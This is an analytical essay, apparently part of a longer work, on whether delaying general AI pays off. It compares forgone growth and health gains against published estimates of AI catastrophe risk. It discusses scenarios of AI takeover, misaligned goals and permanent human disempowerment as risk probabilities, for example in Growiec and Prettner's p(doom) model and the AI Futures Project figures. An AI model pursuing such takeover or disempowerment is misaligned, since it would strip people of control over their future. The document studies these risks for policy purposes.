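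Barnett also argues that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, given that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years. The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict in one respect, because extinction is permanent. But Barnett can fairly demand a reason to think that a few years of delay would permanently change who controls the future rather than postpone the same outcome.

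### Why public policy might leave the far future out

Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments shouldn't base catastrophe policy on the far future, even if Bostrom is right about its value. Many citizens reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this idea would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny cuts in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley include missed cures among these sacrifices, since very cautious regulation could deny people technologies that would extend their lives. They conclude that no democracy could keep such a policy for long.

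They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, based on what citizens will pay to lower their own risk of death, and this still supports a lot of prevention. By their estimate, about 80 percent of the American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025, so ignoring everyone born later reduces the benefit by only about a fifth. If citizens would also pay something to protect humanity's long-term prospects, governments should count that too, which would in effect let voters choose k.

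Shulman and Thornley also expect this approach to reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy based on the far future. That seems less likely for delaying AI. Most of the measures they propose, such as better vaccines and AI safety research, don't delay other cures, but a long delay to AI might. If general AI would end all deaths, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be far too little to justify a ten-year delay when counting only living people, but easily enough by Bostrom's standard.

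### What spending reveals about people's values

Barnett prefers to infer values from behaviour. Societies spend heavily on health care and medical research and very little on preventing extinction. Governments run up debt, households save little and birth rates are falling. Barnett takes this as evidence that people care much more about those now alive than about humanity's survival for its own sake.

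Greenblatt replied that the same method would show that people hardly care about dying of old age, since research on ageing gets even less money than catastrophe prevention and many people ignore simple ways to live longer. Greenblatt suggested that a fairer reading of behaviour might start from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 percent a year, and halve it to allow for people's concern for children, which again gives roughly 0.1 percentage points. Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine slows the damage of ageing under other names, as campaigns against smoking do, and that people would pay a lot for a treatment that worked. Greenblatt largely accepted this.

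Low public spending on preventing catastrophes is weak evidence of how much people value preventing them. A country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the world, whereas a person who buys medicine gets the benefit. Voters may also doubt that the money would work. Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which is estimated partly from choices such as buying smoke alarms and asking for higher pay in dangerous jobs. Those choices imply that Americans should want their government to spend far more on preventing catastrophes than it does. Private behaviour is a better guide than public budgets to how much people value their own survival, though it is less informative about how they value future generations.

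### Adding lives to lost output

A full break-even figure counts both the lives a delay fails to save and the income it gives up. If general AI would immediately prevent a tenth of deaths, a ten-year delay must cut catastrophe risk by 0.73 percentage points to make up for the lives lost. In the lasting-gap case from the basic calculation, it must cut the risk by another 0.49 points to make up for the lost output, for a total of about 1.2 points.

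That total is too high if the lost output includes sales of the treatments that would prevent those deaths, because it then counts the same benefit twice. Health care makes up nearly a fifth of US output, and a growth forecast may include such sales. If they made up a fifth of the lost output, removing them would lower the output part to 0.39 points and the total to 1.1. The alternative is to keep the sales in output and count only the part of each life's value that exceeds the price of the treatment.

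Counting earnings can cause the same error. US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain. That pay reflects everything a worker would lose by dying, including future spending. If AI keeps people alive and working, total GDP rises, but the value of their lives already includes what they would consume, so adding the two counts that consumption twice. Using output per person, as the basic calculation does, avoids most of this problem. Jones's result for halved mortality already combines longer lives with higher income, so adding a separate count of deaths to it would also be a mistake.

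Some health gains appear in neither count. A drug that relieves chronic pain may prevent no deaths and add little to GDP beyond its price, yet patients might value it at many times what they pay. Including such gains would raise the cut in risk needed to justify delay.

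## Choosing the risk figure: published probabilities of catastrophe

If a delay has to cut the probability of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points to be justified, someone who puts that probability at 0.4 percent has to reject it, because removing the whole risk would achieve only a third of the required cut. The delay would have to remove about a quarter of a 5 percent risk, or about an eighth of a 10 percent risk. Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove. Jones's 2025 baseline assumes a 1 percent risk and that safety spending can eliminate at most half of it, so even unlimited spending would reduce the risk by only half a percentage point.

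The value of postponement alone also depends on the starting risk. Postponing a 0.4 percent risk by ten years is worth 0.18 years of consumption, while postponing a 10 percent risk by ten years is worth 4.5. The ten-year delay with a lasting gap lost output worth 0.875 years of consumption. Postponement alone would make up for that loss if the starting risk were above about 2 percent, and published estimates fall both above and below that figure.

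### What AI researchers answered

The most cited figures come from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2023, before most of the progress that now worries people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and nearly all also answered one about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people).

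| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad", for example by causing extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

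Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. The 100-year limit made almost no difference. Both results suggest that many people were reporting a general level of worry and paying little attention to the exact event.

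The choice between median and mean changes the figure more than the choice of question does. As with growth forecasts, a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about three times the median for the first question. A small group of very worried researchers raises the mean, so a reader who distrusts their estimates has a reason to use a figure closer to the median of 5 percent.

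Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not yet released the results when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the research group behind the survey defends its method. A newer survey covers the pace of AI development but gives no probability of catastrophe. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35 percent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

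### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to specialists and to "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its first large exercise was a tournament from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *#200* that they asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and about 0.4 percent.

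The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked panelists for separate forecasts for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or beats the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Superforecasters, 2022 | Specialists, 2022 | Experts, 2026, slow progress | Experts, 2026, rapid progress |
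|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 0.7% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

The rapid-progress column is the most useful for a decision about general AI, because its figures apply if something close to general AI exists. Panellists on both sides wrote that faster progress raises the danger by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

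### Named estimates in 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this alongside estimates from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Dario Amodei, who has given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure is about future systems, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* noted that he rated the risk from existing models as low.

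Individual estimates cover nearly the whole possible range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99 percent. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers catastrophe much less likely than nuclear war.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes that 18 months of full-speed development, from automated coding to AI that beats top experts, would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Takeover here means that humanity permanently loses power, whether or not extinction follows. The forecasters offer the figure "for the sake of example" while explaining how regulators could set a risk limit, and they describe themselves as highly uncertain. In the same example, the risk is around 40 percent under a safety regime that still keeps the United States ahead of China.

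### Converting between outcomes

A looser definition of catastrophe can produce a much higher probability. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The threshold for catastrophe was, for example, a million deaths (about one person in 8,200) or $100 billion in losses. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but only a 5 percent chance, even with rapid progress, of one that kills a tenth of humanity by then.

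The break-even calculation requires the probability that an average person dies in a catastrophe. In 2022, specialists gave a 3 percent chance of extinction, a quarter of the 12 percent they gave for catastrophe. Applying the same ratio to the 2026 panel's 10 percent gives a rough estimate of 2.5 percent for extinction by 2100. The other 7.5 percent covers disasters that kill more than a tenth of people, which adds at least 0.75 percentage points to an average person's risk. The total is a little over 3 percent.

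Estimates of takeover need a different discount. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die in an AI takeover. Halving the AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate of takeover gives about a 37 percent chance of dying in one. Someone who sees permanent loss of control as nearly as bad as death should apply a smaller discount. The same problem affects the 2023 survey, which combined extinction with disempowerment. Based on the written comments, Grace suspects that literal extinction was a small part of what respondents had in mind.

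### Converting between dates

A probability over one period becomes a yearly hazard rate in two steps. If P is the probability of catastrophe over T years, the cumulative hazard is

H = −ln(1 − P),

and dividing H by T gives the average hazard rate. A 10 percent risk over ten years has a cumulative hazard of 0.105, or about 1.05 percent a year. At such low probabilities, simply dividing 10 by 10 is nearly as good. For the 75 percent example, which Gan converts in the same way, H is 1.386 over 18 months. That is a hazard of 0.077 a month, and the chance of catastrophe within the first year is 60 percent, where simple division would suggest 50.

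A rate estimated for one decade may not hold over a longer period. Hubinger's 10 percent per decade would total 54 percent by 2100 if it continued, but nothing in the original statement implies that it would. The danger may peak when AI first surpasses people and then fall. The 2026 panel's figures for rapid progress imply a decline, from about 0.2 percent a year between mid-2026 and 2050 to about 0.1 percent a year after that. At those rates, the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years is about 2 percent. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times as high, even though it counts only outcomes in which everyone dies.

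A monthly limit has the same weakness. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent corresponds to three companies that each run a risk of about 1 percent a month for roughly 17 months. If the companies kept to the same limit for three years, the total risk would be 66 percent.

Hazard rates also don't show whether waiting avoids the danger or only postpones it. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up for every month that a model of a given ability is in use, from step hazard, which comes from creating a more capable one. Slower progress adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. An estimate of a delay's benefit therefore shouldn't treat each year's hazard as permanently avoided. It is safer to use the total one-time probability of catastrophe from deploying general AI, whenever that happens.

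### Whether general AI arrives at all

Many published figures include the chance that nobody builds general AI in the period, while the calculation assumes that somebody does. Dividing the figure by the probability that general AI is built in that period corrects this, provided the catastrophe can't happen without it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050. Someone who reads that as an even chance and puts AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent is estimating a 10 percent risk if general AI arrives by then.

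Answers to the 2023 question about high-level machine intelligence are already conditional on such AI existing, and the panel's figures for its rapid scenario nearly are. Dividing either set of figures by the probability that such AI is built would exaggerate the risk.

### Reasons for distrust

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The best evidence for that view is a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on question wording. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

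Grace doubts that the same effect distorts the survey of AI researchers. A respondent who meant 0.0001 percent and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5, and many wrote 10 or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who had not. These are good reasons to think that the researchers meant roughly what they wrote, though nobody seems to have asked them the "1 in X" version of the question.

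Only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team contacted took part, which leaves room for error. People worried about AI may be keener to answer, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement critics accuse of distracting attention from harms AI already causes. But an influx of activists can't explain the 5 percent median, because respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else. The invitation also did not mention risk, and the team paid participants $50. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates answered less often and gave higher risks, so some of the bias is toward lower estimates.

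Selection bias is a much bigger problem when a survey samples people who chose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of Grace's main question from people arriving for a talk at Harvard. Their median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent band.

Researchers look less alarmed when the question is open-ended. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* let thousands of them describe their worries in their own words, and extinction was not prominent in the answers. This is compatible with a median of 5 percent, because a person can think a disaster has a 1 in 20 chance and still worry mostly about misinformation, which 86 percent of Grace's respondents called a substantial or extreme concern.

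### The gap between the groups

In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did. The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other after they argued their cases.

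There are reasons to trust each group. Superforecasters have been right more often about elections and wars, but those questions resolve within a year or two and usually have precedents. Specialists know the technology, but people who choose to study a danger tend to believe in it already. In the tournament, 42 percent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, despite their technical skill, had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety.

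In 2026 the superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, higher than the experts' 62 percent, so their low figures for catastrophe don't come from a general reluctance to believe in harm from AI. They disagree with the experts about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill most people, and ordinary accidents can't settle that.

A track record can't show which forecast of extinction is right either, because humanity has never gone extinct and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it did. Accurate forecasts on related questions are weak evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. This counts against the idea that alarmed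 people simply overestimate AI's progress, but people who can predict how capable AI will become may not be able to predict what it will do.

### The case for using the numbers anyway

A government that allows general AI at full speed, or stops it, is acting on some view of the danger, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. Grace argues that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. The survey also disproved the once common claim that nobody working in AI was worried. Still, Grace treats the answers as rough estimates and would rather people study the risk more closely than act on the exact figures.

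Rough estimates can still settle some cases. When lost output was the only cost, a ten-year delay with full economic catch-up broke even if it cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points. That is about a sixth of the superforecasters' 0.4 percent and less than a hundredth of Hubinger's 10 percent, so a reader may not need to decide who is right. The choice matters when the required cut is 1.2 points, because that is more than the total risk the superforecasters estimated but less than Hubinger's estimate.

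Uncertainty about whom to believe also tends to raise the figure. Someone who gives the superforecasters' 0.4 percent nine times as much weight as Hubinger's 10 percent should use 1.36 percent, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. A weighted average gives extreme estimates a lot of influence, so the weights need as much thought as the estimates.

### Which starting risks to use

| Starting risk | Where it comes from | Adjustment |
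|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Superforecasters, 2022, extinction from AI by 2100 | None |
| 3% | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026, rapid progress, by 2100 | Converted from 10% for catastrophe |
| 10% | Hubinger, 2026, extinction within a decade | None, though the estimate was "above" 10% |
| 37% | AI Futures Project, full-speed development | Halved from 75% for takeover |

The 3 percent figure is a reasonable middle value. The 2023 researchers' median of 5 percent is close to it if about half of that 5 percent represents deaths, and Jones's 1 percent is deliberately conservative. The 0.4 percent is probably too low for this purpose, since it predates four years of rapid progress and includes futures without general AI. A 10 percent risk suits readers who find the specialists closest to the technology more convincing than the forecasters. The 37 percent is best used only to test how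 far a conclusion holds, because it depends on an illustrative number and a guess about how many people a takeover would kill.

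## How the answer moves across both ranges

Before a ten-year delay is worthwhile, it may have to cut the probability of catastrophe by 12 percentage points or by nothing at all, depending on which published figures go into the formula. The two tables below apply the delay formula from the extension of Jones's second model. The inputs are:

- **Growth:** 2 percent a year without AI, and 2.5 or 10 percent with it.
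- **Share forgone:** all of the uplift, so that growth stays at 2 percent during the delay, or half of it, so that narrow AI raises growth to 2.25 or 6 percent.
- **Starting risk:** 1, 5 or 20 percent, all of it on the day of deployment.
- **Value of life:** a year of life is worth 6 years of today's consumption, with γ at 1 or 2.
- **Discounting:** 2 percent a year, half of it for deaths and half for impatience.
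- **Health:** no change in the first table. In the second, general AI halves mortality from the day of deployment, and narrow AI does nothing for it.

"None" means the delay is worthwhile even if the risk stays the same. "Impossible" means the required cut, given in brackets, is larger than the starting risk.

**Break-even cut in percentage points, no health gains**

| γ | Growth with AI | Share forgone | 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
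|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | Half | None | None | None |
| 2 | 2.5% | All | 0.13 | None | None |
| 2 | 10% | Half | 0.6 | None | None |
| 2 | 10% | All | Impossible (1.7) | 0.9 | None |
| 1 | 2.5% | Half | 0.2 | None | None |
| 1 | 2.5% | All | 0.6 | None | None |
| 1 | 10% | Half | Impossible (3.7) | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 10% | All | Impossible (7.7) | Impossible (6.9) | 3.9 |

**Break-even cut in percentage points, mortality halved**

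| γ | Growth with AI | Share forgone | 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | Half | Impossible (5.4) | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | All | Impossible (5.6) | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 10% | Half | Impossible (5.9) | Impossible (5.1) | 1.9 |
| 2 | 10% | All | Impossible (6.8) | Impossible (6.0) | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.5% | Half | Impossible (5.6) | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.5% | All | Impossible (6.0) | Impossible (5.2) | 2.4 |
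| 1 | 10% | Half | Impossible (8.6) | Impossible (7.9) | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10% | All | Impossible (12.2) | Impossible (11.4) | 8.3 |

### Too little risk to wait, or too much to hurry

Waiting postpones both the benefits of AI and the danger. The value of the postponed benefits doesn't depend on the starting risk, but postponing the danger is worth more when that risk is higher. With γ at 2, growth of 10 percent and the whole uplift forgone, the postponed benefits are worth 1.96 percentage points of risk. Each point of starting risk then reduces the required cut by about 0.22 points, because roughly a fifth of the future's discounted value lies in the next ten years. The required cut is therefore 1.7 points at a 1 percent starting risk and 0.9 points at 5 percent. At 20 percent, postponing the danger for a decade is worth more than the postponed benefits, so delay is justified even without a cut.

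Every row therefore has a lower risk boundary, below which waiting isn't worthwhile even if it removes the whole risk, and an upper one, above which waiting is worthwhile even if AI gets no safer. The next table gives both boundaries for cases where the delay forgoes the whole uplift, along with the risk above which never deploying AI is better than deploying it now.

| Case | No cut is enough below | Never deploying beats deploying now above | No cut is needed above |
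|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% growth, γ = 2 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2.5% growth, γ = 1 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 9% |
| 10% growth, γ = 1 | 6.6% | 36% | 40% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2, mortality halved | 5.8% | 29% | 32% |
| 10% growth, γ = 1, mortality halved | 10% | 59% | 61% |

Some cuts are arithmetically possible but would be very hard to achieve. With halved mortality, growth of 2.5 percent and γ at 2, the delay would have to remove 4.7 percentage points of a 5 percent risk. If safety work can remove at most half of the risk, as Jones's 2025 baseline assumes, the cuts required in six more entries in the two main tables become impossible.

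Under a more optimistic model, every cut in the tables would be achievable if the starting risk were high enough. In Gan's main scenario, doing safety research first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. That result requires safety research to be at least moderately productive, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk.

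### When never deploying beats both

In all 12 table entries marked "None", a delay is worthwhile even if the risk doesn't fall. When that delay ends, another will be worthwhile, and so on without limit, so never deploying would be better still. These entries are therefore useful only if general AI will arrive eventually.

A permanent ban beats both deploying now and delaying if the risk is too high today and would still be too high after the delay. With 10 percent growth, γ at 2 and no health gains, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent today and 4.0 percent in ten years. It falls because people will be richer by then and have less to gain. If the starting risk is 5 percent, the delay must cut it by 1.0 percentage points to beat a ban, slightly more than the 0.9 needed to beat deploying now. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the delay must cut it by 16 points to beat a ban.

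Good narrow AI strengthens the case for a ban. If it kept growth at 6 percent forever, the risk limit for deploying now would fall from 4.9 to 1.2 percent, because people would get most of the way to the ceiling on utility without general AI. But if mortality were halved, deploying now would beat a ban at every starting risk in the table.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. Where a delay would be justified without any cut in risk, the average includes a negative number, whose size is how much the risk could rise before the delay stopped being justified.

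| Change | Average effect on the break-even (points) | Range of effects, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| General AI halves mortality | +5.2 | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Starting risk rises from 1% to 20% | −3.7 | 3.0 to 4.1 |
| Growth with AI rises from 2.5% to 10% | +3.0 | 0.4 to 7.2 |
| γ falls from 2 to 1 | +2.5 | 0.2 to 6.3 |
| Share forgone rises from half to all | +1.2 | 0.1 to 4.0 |

Growth and γ matter mainly in combination. Lowering γ from 2 to 1 adds 4.5 points on average when growth is 10 percent but only 0.5 when it is 2.5 percent.

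The health gain ranks first partly because halving mortality is a large change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress. In Jones's model, that would raise the average lifespan from 100 to 110 years. With 10 percent growth, γ at 2 and a 5 percent risk, the ten-year gain would raise the break-even from 0.9 to 1.8 points, while halving mortality would raise it to 6.0.

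Narrow AI's contribution to medicine also matters more than its contribution to growth. In the same halved-mortality case, the break-even falls from 6.0 to 5.1 points if narrow AI supplies half of the extra growth during the delay. If it instead supplies half of the fall in mortality, the break-even falls to 3.3 points, which makes it possible to justify a delay that could not be justified before.

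The value of longer lives depends on whose point of view the calculation takes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare a selfish individual with a dynasty, a family line that cares about its descendants. The individual sees no difference between dying alone and dying with everyone else. In a dynasty that stays the same size, births make up for deaths, so its discount rate depends only on the risk of extinction, not on individual mortality.

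Jones's formula behaves the same way. If births fell by as much as deaths, halving mortality would leave the planner's discount rate unchanged, and the second main table would match the first. But few people would consider a new birth full compensation for their own death. The second table also holds for a single person, without considering births, and that seems the better way to read it.

The discount rate matters less than the inputs in the ranking. With 10 percent growth, γ at 2 and a 5 percent risk, the break-even is 0.5 points at a total discount rate of 1 percent, 0.9 at the standard 2 percent and 1.2 at 3 percent.

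### Growth and danger probably rise together

The tables let a reader pair any growth rate with any risk, but growth and risk both depend on how capable AI becomes. Jones warns that AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the futures where it raises living standards the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimates that an AI catastrophe this century is five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow, and economists also expect faster growth if progress is rapid.

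Pairing a growth rate with a risk that doesn't fit it can therefore mislead. Pairing 2.5 percent growth with a 20 percent risk makes delay look easy to justify in every row of the first table, but AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would probably raise growth by more than half a point. Pairing 10 percent growth with a 1 percent risk makes delay look impossible to justify in most rows, but it assumes that a technology able to transform the economy within a few years would be almost harmless.

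The link is fairly loose, though. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s even with very capable AI. Someone can consistently believe that such AI would be very dangerous and that growth would be limited by the time it takes to build power plants and factories and by firms that are slow to change, because a catastrophe could happen before every business had adopted the technology.

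Those growth forecasts may also reflect some of the risk of catastrophe. Several of the economists said existential risk, social collapse and war could affect growth in the rapid scenario. The formula accounts for catastrophe separately, so its growth rate should be the one expected if AI turns out to be safe. A forecast that allows for disasters would be too low.

The middle values discussed earlier, a growth uplift of 2 points and a starting risk of 3 percent, fit together because both assume rapid progress. If a ten-year delay forgoes the whole uplift and there are no health gains, the delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by 0.4 points with γ at 2, or by 2.1 points with γ at 1. Including a health gain of ten years of life expectancy raises the break-even cut with γ at 2 to 1.3 points.

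### Averaging over scenarios

Someone who is unsure which scenario is right might be tempted to average the break-even figures. This can give the wrong decision, because a break-even figure doesn't show how much is at stake on either side of it. The gain from a delay is

gain = B × (actual cut in risk − break-even cut),

where B is the value today of everything after the delay, if people survive deployment.

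The example below sets γ to 2 and assumes that there are no health gains, the whole uplift is forgone, and the delay does not make AI safer. Values are in years of today's consumption per person.

| | Mild scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 2.5% | 10% |
| Risk, now and after the delay | 1% | 20% |
| Break-even cut in the table | 0.13 points | None |
| Value of deploying now | 324.5 | 273.3 |
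| Value of waiting | 324.1 | 280.0 |
| Gain from waiting | −0.4 | +6.6 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, a delay that doesn't reduce the risk still gains an average of 3.1 years of consumption compared with deploying now, because waiting loses very little in the mild scenario and gains a great deal in the extreme one. Judging the delay by the average break-even of 0.07 points would wrongly reject it. The average gain is still 0.6 years if the extreme scenario has only a 14 percent chance, the probability that economists gave to rapid progress.

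Treating "None" as zero causes the error in this example. Averaging can also err in the other direction, making the required cut look too small, because a percentage point of risk destroys more value in a richer future. With logarithmic utility, a delay needs no cut if growth is 2.5 percent and the risk is 5 percent, but it needs a cut of 3.9 points if growth is 10 percent and the risk is 20 percent. The average is about 2.0 points. A delay that cut the risk by 2.1 points in both cases would exceed that average but lower expected welfare by about 0.7 years of consumption. The future after the delay is worth about 50 percent more in the faster-growing case, so the loss there outweighs the gain in the slower-growing case.

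The right procedure is to calculate the expected value of deploying now and of waiting in each scenario, weight both by the scenario's probability, and compare the totals. The scenarios should differ in how much safety work reduces risk, as well as in growth and initial risk, because a larger initial risk leaves more room for reduction.

Averaging works for uncertainty about facts, but uncertainty about γ is partly about values and is harder to average. A future with 10 percent growth is worth 550 years of today's consumption with logarithmic utility and 342 with γ at 2. A plain average would therefore give the logarithmic view more influence simply because its numbers for wealth are larger. Reporting the answers for each γ separately is more informative.

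### How Growiec and Prettner's results compare

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner make the link between growth and danger part of the structure of their model. They divide the future with four questions. Does AI arrive that can do all economically valuable work better than people? If so, does it take over the main decisions? If it does, are its goals wrong from the start? And if they are right at first, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change? Calling the probabilities of "yes" p₁ to p₄, the chance of doom is

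p₁ p₂ [p₃ + (1 − p₃) p₄].

Doom means extinction or permanent disempowerment. Explosive growth also requires a takeover in this model, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy. Growiec and Prettner give illustrative values for several outlooks. The last column below shows the chance of a takeover that goes well and brings explosive growth, calculated by multiplying their numbers.

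| Outlook | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Safe explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | 95% | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | 0% |
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2% |

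The second and fourth outlooks have similar overall chances of doom, but a delay would postpone far more in the fourth. In the second, there is a one-half chance that general AI never arrives, but if it does, the chance of doom is 37.5 percent, about two and a half times the fourth outlook's 15 percent. Two people who give nearly the same probability of catastrophe could therefore reasonably disagree about waiting.

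The assumption that explosive growth needs a takeover is debatable. AI could do nearly all the work while people still made a few important decisions, such as whether to approve a new weapon or a new generation of AI. Growiec and Prettner reply that anyone who kept people involved would lose out to competitors. That is plausible for trading or warfare, but governments already require slow human approval for drugs and power plants, and every competitor has to accept it.

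The paper's main results compare having AI with never having it. Its preferred inputs are a γ of 1.5, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, which give the 0.28 percent limit on immediate risk. With these inputs, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 5 percent discount rate, the minimum falls to 118 years.

Growth affects these limits less than γ does. Raising growth with AI from 5 to 40 percent increases the acceptable immediate risk from 0.11 to 0.30 percent when γ is 1.5, and from 9 to 53 percent when γ is 1. At any growth rate in that range, moving γ from 1.5 to 1 multiplies the limit by about 80 or more.

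Their preferred inputs can also go into the delay formula. With γ at 1.5 and the whole uplift forgone, a ten-year delay is justified without any cut in risk if the starting risk is above 0.35 percent, as it is in all three cases in the main tables. With γ at 1, even eliminating the risk would not justify the delay if the starting risk is below about 12 percent, and a 20 percent risk would have to fall by 9 percentage points.

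Replacing the very high value of life behind the 0.35 percent limit with Jones's figure raises the limit to about 20 percent. No cut would then be enough to justify delay if the starting risk were below about 5 percent. The value of life can therefore matter as much as any input in the ranking.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to make AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, given the same 30 percent growth and 3 percent discount rate. Giving up that much, or seven eighths, would keep them only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be, because consumption growing at 30 percent a year multiplies eightfold in that time. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction, followed by another 1 percent risk 50 years later, they would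 give up a quarter. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a very different view by considering only people who already exist. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Most of the disagreement is about health. Growiec and Prettner don't count longer lives as a benefit of AI in their main calculations. They acknowledge that AI might reduce other dangers, but consider this a small benefit because natural disasters threaten humanity's survival only once in hundreds of thousands of years. That reasoning applies to the survival of the species, but a living person has around a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and reducing that chance is the benefit that changes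 the results in the delay tables most.

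## How long a delay the reasoning supports

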